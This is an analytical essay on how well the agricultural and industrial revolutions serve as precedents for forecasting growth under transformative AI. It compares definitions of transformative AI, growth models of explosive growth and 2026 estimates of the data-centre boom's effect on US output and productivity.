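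All six lines turn sharply between 1800 and 1880. World life expectancy had varied by perhaps five years before industrialisation, and then rose by about 36. The fall of Rome, the Scientific Revolution and the Black Death, which by Muehlhauser's estimate killed almost 10% of the world's population, had no lasting effect on any of the lines. Muehlhauser concludes that nothing else in recorded history had an effect close to that of the Industrial Revolution. Farming might have, but it began before written records, and the data on welfare are too poor to tell.

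The contrast is probably real, but the chart exaggerates it. Three of the six lines are flat before 1800 partly because Muehlhauser had to assume values for those years. The GDP figures show income per head rising about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000, but the rise is about eightfold without De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods. The chart also has a linear scale, on which even growth at a constant rate seems to take off at the end. However, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, a companion post by Muehlhauser, reports that the jump still appears on a logarithmic scale.

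These six measures are also not independent evidence, because income, poverty, energy and weapons all depend on productivity. Muehlhauser guesses that a statistical analysis would reduce most of human welfare to productivity and political freedom. There are no long-run data on happiness or the strength of people's relationships. Figures for slavery are also missing, and Muehlhauser suspects that they would not have moved with the other measures until about 1900.

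These indicators do not support the classic dates of the Industrial Revolution either, because they turn at the end of that period or after it. Energy use gives the earliest signal for Britain. In E. A. Wrigley's figures, total energy use in England and Wales tripled during the eighteenth century while the population grew by about 70%, so energy use per person rose by roughly 80%. Output per head rose by less than half as much. But energy use grew more than twice as fast between 1800 and 1850 as it had in the eighteenth century, so the sharpest acceleration still came in the nineteenth.

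### Counting technologies

Another approach is to count the technologies themselves. People who expect a "fourth industrial revolution" usually count one revolution each for steam, electricity and computing, then add AI or a group of new technologies that includes it. Longer lists divide the same history into more periods. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) includes one, based mainly on the work of Robert Ayres, that shows the general-purpose technologies of each period. The economist Carlota Perez summarises her own similar list in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024).

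| Ayres's periods, with their technologies | Perez's revolutions |
|---|---|
| 1770–1800: steam power | 1770s: the first industrial revolution |
| 1825–1850: factories and railways | 1830s: steam and railways |
| 1860–1900: electricity and the internal combustion engine | 1870s: steel, electricity and heavy engineering |
| 1930–1950: mass production | 1910s: oil, cars and mass production |
| From 1980: computers and the internet | 1970s: computing and telecommunications |

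Ayres counts his first two periods together as the first industrial revolution, so the difference between a count of four and a count of five depends partly on how the periods are grouped. The dates are also imprecise. Ayres says coal replaced water power between 1770 and 1800, but British industry still got as much power from water as from steam in 1830.

Perez defines a technological revolution as a cluster of closely connected innovations that transforms the whole economy. It usually includes a cheap input that every industry can use, such as coal or oil, and a new infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster and cheaper. A single technology does not qualify on its own. Electricity, for example, changed factories, cities and homes, but Perez treats it as part of the revolution that began with cheap steel, because generators and long-distance cables needed steel.

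She treats AI in the same way. It depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors, so AI belongs to the computing revolution that started in the 1970s. Her closest comparison is plastics, which spread through every industry in the middle of the age of mass production. AI might help start a sixth revolution together with biotechnology and new materials.

But dependence on earlier technology doesn't settle whether AI is a separate revolution. Railways needed iron and steam engines that British firms had developed during the first revolution, yet Perez counts railways as a separate revolution. By her definition, AI could also qualify if every industry came to use cheap machine reasoning as an input. Her classification is also a poor measure of the size of a technology's effects, since a technology could have enormous effects and still count as part of the computing revolution.

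Both lists contain more revolutions than there are lasting accelerations in growth, mainly because a technology adds to growth only while it is spreading. If an economy grows by 0.2% a year and a new technology raises output by half over fifty years, growth rises to about 1% a year while the technology spreads, then falls back to 0.2%. If a second technology of the same size arrives just as the first runs out, growth stays at 1%. Five such technologies in a row would produce 250 years of steady growth with only one acceleration, at the beginning. Each of the last four would be as important as the first, because without it growth would have fallen back to 0.2%.

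This is a serious objection to the rule of one revolution per acceleration, and the American record fits it fairly well. Output per head in the United States has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, through steam, electricity and computing. The British record fits less well. By Broadberry's figures, output per head grew by only 0.8% a year from 1870 to 1913, after Perez's third revolution had begun, and growth slowed from 2.4% to 1.7% a year after 1973, just as her fifth was starting. Supporters of such lists can reply that the gains came later, but they would have to specify the delay in advance.

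The lists also have no agreed threshold for inclusion. The only justification for including mass production but not synthetic materials is a historian's judgement that mass production was broader.

### Definitions of transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" depends on the same comparisons. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition doesn't specify which measure of growth to use. A comparable transition would make growth a little over three times as fast if the benchmark is British output per head, but 144 times as fast if it is Hanson's model of the world economy.

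Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which the forum LessWrong reproduces. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that later becomes the main cause of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
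- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, for example as a weapon or a means of surveillance.

The second condition refers to neither growth nor history, so someone could test it by giving AI systems the tasks and comparing the costs, before AI has any effect on GDP. It also seems stricter than the comparison it is meant to make precise. Textiles, metals and machine-making provided only 13.4% of British jobs in 1851, so British machinery would probably have failed an equivalent test even then, several decades after the Industrial Revolution began.

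Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky was writing, later said that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, because talk of a fourth industrial revolution had led them to imagine something much smaller. To show the intended scale, it published Muehlhauser's chart of six indicators, on which electricity and computing do not stand out as separate events. It added that the effects might become more or less inevitable long before anyone could see them, as those of the Industrial Revolution may have been by 1810. If so, AI could meet the definition while growth was still normal, and people at the time could not confirm it from the statistics.

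Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reviewed four definitions of the term, including Karnofsky's, and found all of them ambiguous. Another writer had asked for "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", for instance, without saying what would count as radical. They proposed that any transformative change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then distinguished three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is:

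- Narrowly transformative AI changes one field for good, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI also causes a radical change in measures of human progress, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, or reverses trends that had seemed permanent.

Only the highest level matches what Karnofsky meant, so the same term now has two meanings that differ greatly in scale. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, avoids this ambiguity by using two terms. He argues that AI is already becoming a general-purpose technology, and would become a "revolutionary technology" if it replaced human labour in most fields.

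These readings depend on growth to very different degrees.

| What would make AI transformative | Does it depend on growth rates? |
|---|---|
| An acceleration as large as the industrial one | Yes |
| A change of similar size in Muehlhauser's six indicators | Partly, since one of the six is GDP per head |
| Irreversible change in most of life | Partly, since a general rise in productivity is one sign of it |
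| Ability to do scientists' work on a technology behind a new transition | Only if people judge the transition by growth |
| Ability to do over half of paid work at human cost | No |
| Irreversible change in one field, such as warfare | No |

Two people can therefore agree on every forecast of GDP and still disagree about whether transformative AI has arrived.

### Why output has an advantage

Defenders of growth as a measure can point out that every broader measure needs weights to combine its parts, and that only output comes with them. Prices show how much cloth people would give up for a ton of coal, but no market sets a price for the right to vote or determines how many years of life a doubling of energy use is worth.

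A measure that combines several indicators can depend heavily on how they are weighted. In Muehlhauser's data, life expectancy rose about 2.2-fold after industrialisation and GDP per head about 33-fold. A geometric average that weights them equally gives an 8.5-fold improvement. The improvement is 4.3-fold if life expectancy gets three-quarters of the weight and 16.8-fold if GDP per head does, and the data give no reason to prefer any of these weightings.

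Using prices as weights does not entirely solve the problem, because prices change. Suppose a country produces 4 bolts of cloth and 80 loaves in 1770, and 40 bolts and 100 loaves in 1830. Bread costs £1 throughout, while cloth falls from £5 to £1. At 1770 prices, output triples, growing 1.8% a year. At 1830 prices, it rises by only two-thirds, or 0.9% a year. Technical progress caused both the extra cloth and the fall in its price, so estimates of growth are most uncertain where technology improves fastest. Historians limit this uncertainty by updating the weights at intervals, but no comparable remedy exists for disagreements about the value of democracy.

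This makes output the better measure for comparing the size of economic changes across centuries, but it is a poor measure of changes that happen outside markets. For example, nuclear weapons permanently altered relations between the great powers, yet a historian could not tell from twentieth-century GDP figures alone that they existed.

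## Using past accelerations to forecast growth under AI

The simplest way to forecast growth from a past acceleration is to divide the growth rate after it by the rate before it, then multiply today's growth rate by the result. The forecast depends almost entirely on which acceleration the forecaster picks and how they measure it.

Hanson forecast the next growth mode from how much each earlier change of mode had shortened the doubling time of world output. In his CES version, output doubles every 6.3 years under industry, and each earlier change shortened the doubling time by a factor of between about 150 and 240. If the next change is similar, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. With a doubling time of two weeks, the world economy would become 67 million times as large in a year. In his sum of exponentials, output doubles every fifteen years under industry, and the four earlier changes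 shortened the doubling time by factors of about 4 to about 270. This version therefore allows a next doubling time as long as four years, or growth of 19% a year.

The British acceleration gives much lower figures. Around the 1830s, growth in output per head rose by a factor of about 3.3, from 0.34% to 1.11% a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts growth per head in the leading economies at about 2% a year since 1900, so the same factor would raise it to about 6.5%. A forecaster could equally well add the difference of 0.77 percentage points, which would raise it to only about 2.8%.

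| Precedent | Calculation | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's CES version | 6.3 years divided by one of three earlier ratios | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |
| Hanson's sum of exponentials | 15 years divided by one of four earlier ratios | 2.6 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |
| British output per head, as a ratio | 2% × (1.11 / 0.34) = 6.5% a year | 11 years |
| British output per head, as a difference | 2% + 0.77 points = 2.8% a year | 25 years |

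Hanson's figures measure total output and the British ones measure output per head, but the difference hardly matters because the longest doubling time is about a thousand times the shortest.

There is some evidence that differences are a better guide than ratios. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, and Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that TFP tends to rise by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. For example, a productivity index that gains 2 points a year grows by 2% when it stands at 100, but by only 1% when it reaches 200. On this view, the growth rate falls during any long period of steady technological advance, so a ratio of growth rates from one century has little meaning in another. Philippon finds that yearly gains increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The first two dates are close to the British trend breaks of 1663 and 1822.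 The third falls in the age of electricity and mass production, which appears in lists of technologies but not in Hanson's modes.

### Two or three cases

Only two of the three similar ratios in Hanson's CES version compare one period of human history with another. The third compares human hunters with the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson notes that brain size is not directly comparable with output. Of the other two ratios, one depends on a few doubtful figures for the number of hunters, and the other on a growth rate for the industrial era that the world has never reached.

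Hanson's dates for the next change vary as widely as his growth rates. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the CES version gives 1976 or 1996, both of which had passed when he revised the paper in 2000. Using brains as the precedent gives 2072. Another way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

Davidson defends a weaker inference, which he calls the "ignorance story", that does not depend on ratios. Growth has risen greatly over the past ten thousand years, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth in the leading economies is too short a record to rule out another rise. The inference also applies if growth moved in steps, because anyone who rules out another step has to explain why the earlier ones happened and why there will be no more.

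This is a good argument against certainty, but it gives little guidance on probability, because the estimate depends on whether one counts time in years or in doublings of output. Two accelerations in about twelve thousand years suggest roughly a 1% chance of another by 2100. But world output has doubled about 25 times since the start of Hanson's series, which suggests a chance of about 22% by 2100 if output keeps growing by 3% a year. Counting in doublings makes sense if larger economies discover new things faster, but that is one of the assumptions the argument was meant to avoid. Both figures cover any acceleration, including a rise in annual growth from 2% to 3%, so neither is the chance of explosive growth specifically.

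Garfinkel, who doubts that growth rose smoothly over thousands of years, concludes more cautiously in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that there is less reason to expect explosive growth in the future than people might suppose. The two positions are compatible, because explosive growth remains possible even if one argument for it fails.

### Technologies that did not speed up growth

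Forecasters who start from the agricultural and industrial revolutions have chosen those cases because growth rose. Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers also changed how people lived, but output per head in the United States kept growing at about 2% a year. If these technologies are the right comparison for AI, it is unlikely to speed up growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept this objection for technologies in general. They would not expect even cheap fusion power to cause explosive growth, which they define, much as Davidson does, as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. They make an exception for AI because it could replace workers. Firms can build more machines and power stations by investing more, but they can't increase the number of workers this way. AI that did people's jobs at low cost would remove this limit.

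This reply is reasonable, but it no longer uses past accelerations as a template. The forecast now depends on what AI can do and how much labour matters to growth, and it would be just as strong if farming and steam power had not changed growth at all.

### One country and the whole world

The British acceleration happened in one country, while Hanson's modes and the 30% threshold concern world output. A national acceleration raises world growth only in proportion to the country's share of world output. If a country with a quarter of world output sped up from 3% to 6.5% a year, and the rest of the world stayed at 3%, world growth would rise to only 3.9%.

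Davidson replies that one country could be enough, if it removed the obstacles to growth and others did not. This argument holds if the country's growth is very fast. A country that started with a quarter of world output and grew by 30% a year, while the others grew by 3%, would produce half of world output in less than five years. If it grew by 6.5% a year instead, reaching half would take 33 years, so an acceleration the size of Britain's in one country would not quickly transform the world economy.

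### Unknown causes and long delays

A ratio also doesn't show what caused the acceleration. In growth accounts for Britain, productivity growth rises by between a fifth and fivefold, depending on how researchers treat land, schooling and capital. If investment in railways was the main cause, a forecaster needs to know whether AI will produce a similar wave of useful investment. If the main cause was coal, which made land less important, the forecaster needs to know which shortage AI would relieve. The usual reply is that economists should model these causes directly instead of extending a curve.

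The delay between invention and growth complicates forecasts of how fast the economy will grow, as well as when growth will speed up, because the same gain produces slower growth if it takes longer to arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in world output spread over 80 years, in which growth would average only 12% a year. For growth to average 30%, the rise would have to happen within 35 years. They think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years, and the same rise over 40 years would mean average growth of 26%.

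However, they expect growth to be uneven and fastest near the end. If every product requires many different tasks, the ones that still need people limit the gains from automating the rest. Those gains would be modest until the last few tasks are automated, which removes the remaining bottleneck. Growth could therefore exceed 30% for some years even if the average stayed lower. Early statistics would also be a poor guide to later growth, since growth would stay slow for most of the transition.

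### Growth far above the historical range

Output per head in the leading economies has never grown by much more than 3% a year over a long period, and explosive growth would be about ten times as fast. China averaged 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, but it was adopting technology that richer countries already had.

Davidson answers that people in the past could have used the same reasoning and been wrong. In the data he uses, world growth first exceeded 0.3% a year around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, both far above anything earlier. This shows that growth can leave its historical range, but it gives only limited support to a forecast of explosive growth, because the earlier tenfold rise took five hundred years and the 3% includes population growth and catch-up by poorer countries. A rise to 30% in this century would have to be much faster and come mostly from higher output per person.

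Experts on growth have generally not expected such high rates. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson found, their average forecast for growth in world output per head up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. All of them thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. Even the 6.5% from the British ratio, treated as an average for the century, is four standard deviations above their average forecast.

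But the survey is weak evidence about AI. The organisers showed the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and did not mention the longer acceleration of growth or any technology that might restart it. They also did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

### How models of explosive growth work

Growth models have an advantage over fitted curves because they can explain why a curve stopped predicting growth well. Roodman's curve of world output fits thousands of years of data but predicts much faster growth than the world has had since 2000. Davidson attributes this gap to falling birth rates, which from about 1880 broke the loop in which more output led to more people and more ideas. AI systems that could do people's work would restore the loop, because an economy could use its extra output to build more of them.

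Davidson acknowledges that the loop may have stopped for another reason, such as new ideas becoming much harder to find, but he thinks falling birth rates are the better explanation. He also thinks constant growth is difficult to explain, because most models produce it only if one of their parameters has exactly the right value. Growth might therefore speed up or slow down in future. Without advanced AI, he expects it to slow because the number of researchers will grow less quickly.

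Erdil and Besiroglu set out the condition for accelerating growth in a short model:

Y = A K^β, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−φ) I^λ.

Y is output, A is productivity, and K is all the inputs that people can increase by investing. I is investment in research. The exponent −φ represents ideas getting harder to find as productivity rises, and λ measures how much research speeds up when people invest more in it. Over the long run, doubling research investment multiplies productivity by 2^(λ/φ). For the United States, λ/φ is about 0.32, so each doubling raises productivity by about 25%.

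Growth accelerates if doubling both K and research investment more than doubles output, because the economy can then afford a still larger increase in the next round. The condition is

β + λ/φ > 1.

With λ/φ at 0.32, β has to be above 0.68. The table shows what happens at different values.

| Situation | β | Output after doubling K and research | Growth with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
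| People do the work that capital cannot | 0.33 | 1.57 times as large | Slows down |
| Threshold | 0.68 | Twice as large | Steady |
| AI replaces labour, but land keeps a 5% share | 0.95 | 2.4 times as large | Speeds up |
| AI replaces labour and nothing else is scarce | 1 | 2.5 times as large | Speeds up |

The value of 0.33 is roughly capital's share of income today, so the economy is well below the threshold now, but would be well above it if AI could replace labour. The model gives this result even though it assumes that ideas keep getting harder to find, so Davidson rejects that objection.

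Explosive growth also requires cheap AI workers. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a cost of $15,000 per worker, assuming that an AI system would need as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations per second. An economy that invested about a fifth of its income could then grow by 30% a year, even with no technological progress. But if the brain performs ten times as many operations, which is within the range of estimates, the economy would have to invest all of its income. With the price of computing halving every two and a half years, offsetting that tenfold increase would take about eight years. The estimate excludes the cost of robots, which many jobs would need.

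Their third argument does not require AI to do everything. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of all tasks, and machines do the rest at almost no cost. All workers can then move to the tasks that still need people. With a plausible value for how easily one task can substitute for another, output becomes 100 times as large. Output rises to a higher level but doesn't keep growing faster, so the annual growth rate depends on how long the rise takes. Growth would be about 30% a year if the rise took 17 years, but under 10% if it took 50. If people had to do a quarter of tasks, and tasks were harder to substitute for one another, output would become only eight times as large.

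### Production, research and land

AI could automate the production of goods, the research that improves technology, or both. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating production has the more reliable effect. In one of their models, technology improves at a constant rate and land is the only input that people cannot increase. Output then grows by

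g = g_A / (1 − α),

where g_A is TFP growth and α is the combined share of all other inputs that people can add to. If TFP grows by 1% a year and only capital can increase, with a share of one-third, output grows by 1.5%. If AI replaces labour and land has a share of 5%, output grows by 20% a year.

The result is very sensitive to the share of land. At 10%, growth would be 10% a year, and at 20%, only 5%. Natural resources now have a share below 5%, according to Trammell and Korinek, but the formula assumes that this share would stay the same as the rest of the economy became much larger. If machines are a poor substitute for land and minerals, resources would take a growing share of income and eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far away, since people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the earth in sunlight. Their argument about physical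 supplies is persuasive, but it does not show how quickly anyone could build the mines and power stations.

Automating research alone has a much smaller effect in their standard case. With λ/φ at about one-third, long-run growth in technology rises from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate. Growth could still be rapid at first. If software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months.

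Growth is more likely to accelerate if AI speeds up its own development. The computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown more slowly. This suggests that λ/φ is above 1 for AI software, so each improvement would add enough research to make the next one come sooner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several kinds of research together, so that progress in one field helps the others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, output becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and 5% of tasks are automated elsewhere.

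Output cannot become infinite, so the model must fail at some point, but it could still be right about the years before that. A more serious problem is that its estimate of the returns to research comes from a period when people did the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that an explosion could take longer if AI researchers cannot easily divide the work among themselves. A million researchers cannot finish a month-long experiment in a few seconds. Trammell and Korinek add that research may need information from the wider economy, such as how a drug works in patients, which would limit progress even with plenty of researchers.

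Under these models, if AI can replace people in nearly all production and research, much faster growth is likely and explosive growth is possible. Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100 at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which gives more than 10% overall. His first figure dates from before ChatGPT and now looks low. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI arrives. These probabilities are judgements about regulation, bottlenecks and the speed of adoption rather than results calculated from the models.

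### Land then and labour now

The British case may be more useful for its mechanism than for its growth rates. An argument from 2026 compares AI with coal, which made British growth less dependent on land. Labour limits growth today as land did then, and AI could remove that limit.

The comparison is right about the economics of bottlenecks, but Britain's gain from relying less on land was fairly small. By Crafts's estimates, land's share of income fell from 22% in 1770 to 9% in 1860. With population growing at 1.34% a year, this fall would reduce the drag from limited land on growth in output per head from 0.29 percentage points a year to 0.12. The gain of 0.17 points is less than a quarter of the British acceleration. It would be about twice as large with the weights that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for land, and it excludes any gains from the coal-powered machines.

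Replacing labour could raise output far more than reducing the need for land did in Britain. Labour receives well over half of national income, so it is a larger constraint to remove. Much of the benefit of needing less land went into supporting more people. An economy that needed less labour could produce more without any increase in population, so the whole gain would appear in output per head. The size of the British acceleration is therefore a poor upper limit for the acceleration AI could cause.

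The British record also suggests that if AI is to free growth from labour as industrialisation freed it from land, labour's share of income should fall before growth speeds up or at about the same time. Land's share had already fallen to 15% by 1830, when the acceleration in output per head was just beginning. Labour's share has not fallen much in the 2020s, which is the main caveat to the argument. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland had, so replacing it in one industry would not relieve shortages in the others.

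A steady national labor share does not show whether AI can grow without more workers, because AI is still a small part of the economy. A better test might be to measure how much of the cost of AI services goes to workers, from chip factories and power stations to software firms. If that share is high, AI cannot expand quickly without more people, however well the models do office work. If it is low and falling, AI could keep growing without them. There seems to be no good estimate of this share yet.

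Even a clear fall in labour's share might not mean that labour was no longer a bottleneck. In Britain, the choice of price index alone determined whether the share appeared to rise or fall between 1800 and 1830. The share can also fall because firms gain market power, which does not remove the bottleneck.

### Early signs in the economic data

In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus tested whether economic data showed signs of approaching explosive growth and, according to Davidson, found none. Davidson accepts this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth will begin within about twenty years, but thinks it is only weak evidence against explosive growth in later decades.

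The models imply that as AI replaced labour, productivity would grow faster, labour's share of income would fall, and investment in computing would take up more of the economy. By late 2026 only the last of these signs was clearly visible. Spending on information-processing equipment was under 2% of US GDP in 2024. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts current spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports projected spending of $10.3 trillion for 2025 to 2032. This would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway boom took.

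Heavy investment shows that companies expect large returns, which they may not get. It also fits several of the competing forecasts. Investors would pay for a large computing industry even if AI turned out to be like electricity, which kept growth going without raising it above its long-run rate.

### AI's effect on growth by late 2026

Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimated how much the data-centre boom had raised American output. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to compare actual spending with what it would have been if investment had followed its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP. About three-quarters of it went on imports, which add nothing to American production, so the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

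The boom also raised share prices, which made households richer and more willing to spend. With this effect included, GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. Furman points out that these results come from a single model. They also depend on the boom continuing. If it ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

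Both figures are changes in the level of GDP. Extra investment began in mid-2024, so a gain of 0.3% amounts to about 0.13 percentage points of growth a year. Crafts's estimate for capital deepening in British railways between 1830 and 1850 is almost the same, at 0.14 points. But Crafts estimated what railways added to production once they were running, while Furman's simulation estimates the demand created by building data centres and leaves out any effect of AI on productivity.

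Estimates of AI's effect on productivity are much rougher. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find only small effects on national productivity. They attribute most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to changes that came before generative AI spread. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, when most firms still made little or no use of AI.

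Furman is slightly more positive. He estimates that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. This is less than 0.1 points a year, out of average labour productivity growth of 2.1%, but more than the 0.02 points a year that steam contributed in Britain between 1800 and 1830. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, while some others have become less productive because they are paying people to experiment with it.

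In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD disagrees that AI has had such an effect. By his calculations, TFP did not account for the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025, and TFP fell in 2026. Small errors in measuring output, equipment or hours can turn measured TFP growth from positive to negative. An effect of 0.1 points a year is too small to detect reliably in national data.

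Furman's best guess is that labour productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley expect. This one-point increase is close to the British difference of 0.77 points, but well below the increase that applying the British ratio would give.

Current figures can test the forecasts of large accelerations better than those of small ones. If growth in output per head had risen from 2% to 6.5% two years ago, output per head would now be about 9% higher than on the old path. A gap that large would be obvious in the data, so an acceleration on that scale has clearly not begun. A rise to 2.8% would have made output per head only 1.6% higher, which an ordinary recovery or a revision to the statistics could also explain.

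The figures are least useful for judging the most extreme forecast. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041. It raises the normal growth rate by less than 0.4% the year before and by 6% in 2041, which would turn growth of 3% into about 3.2%. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.
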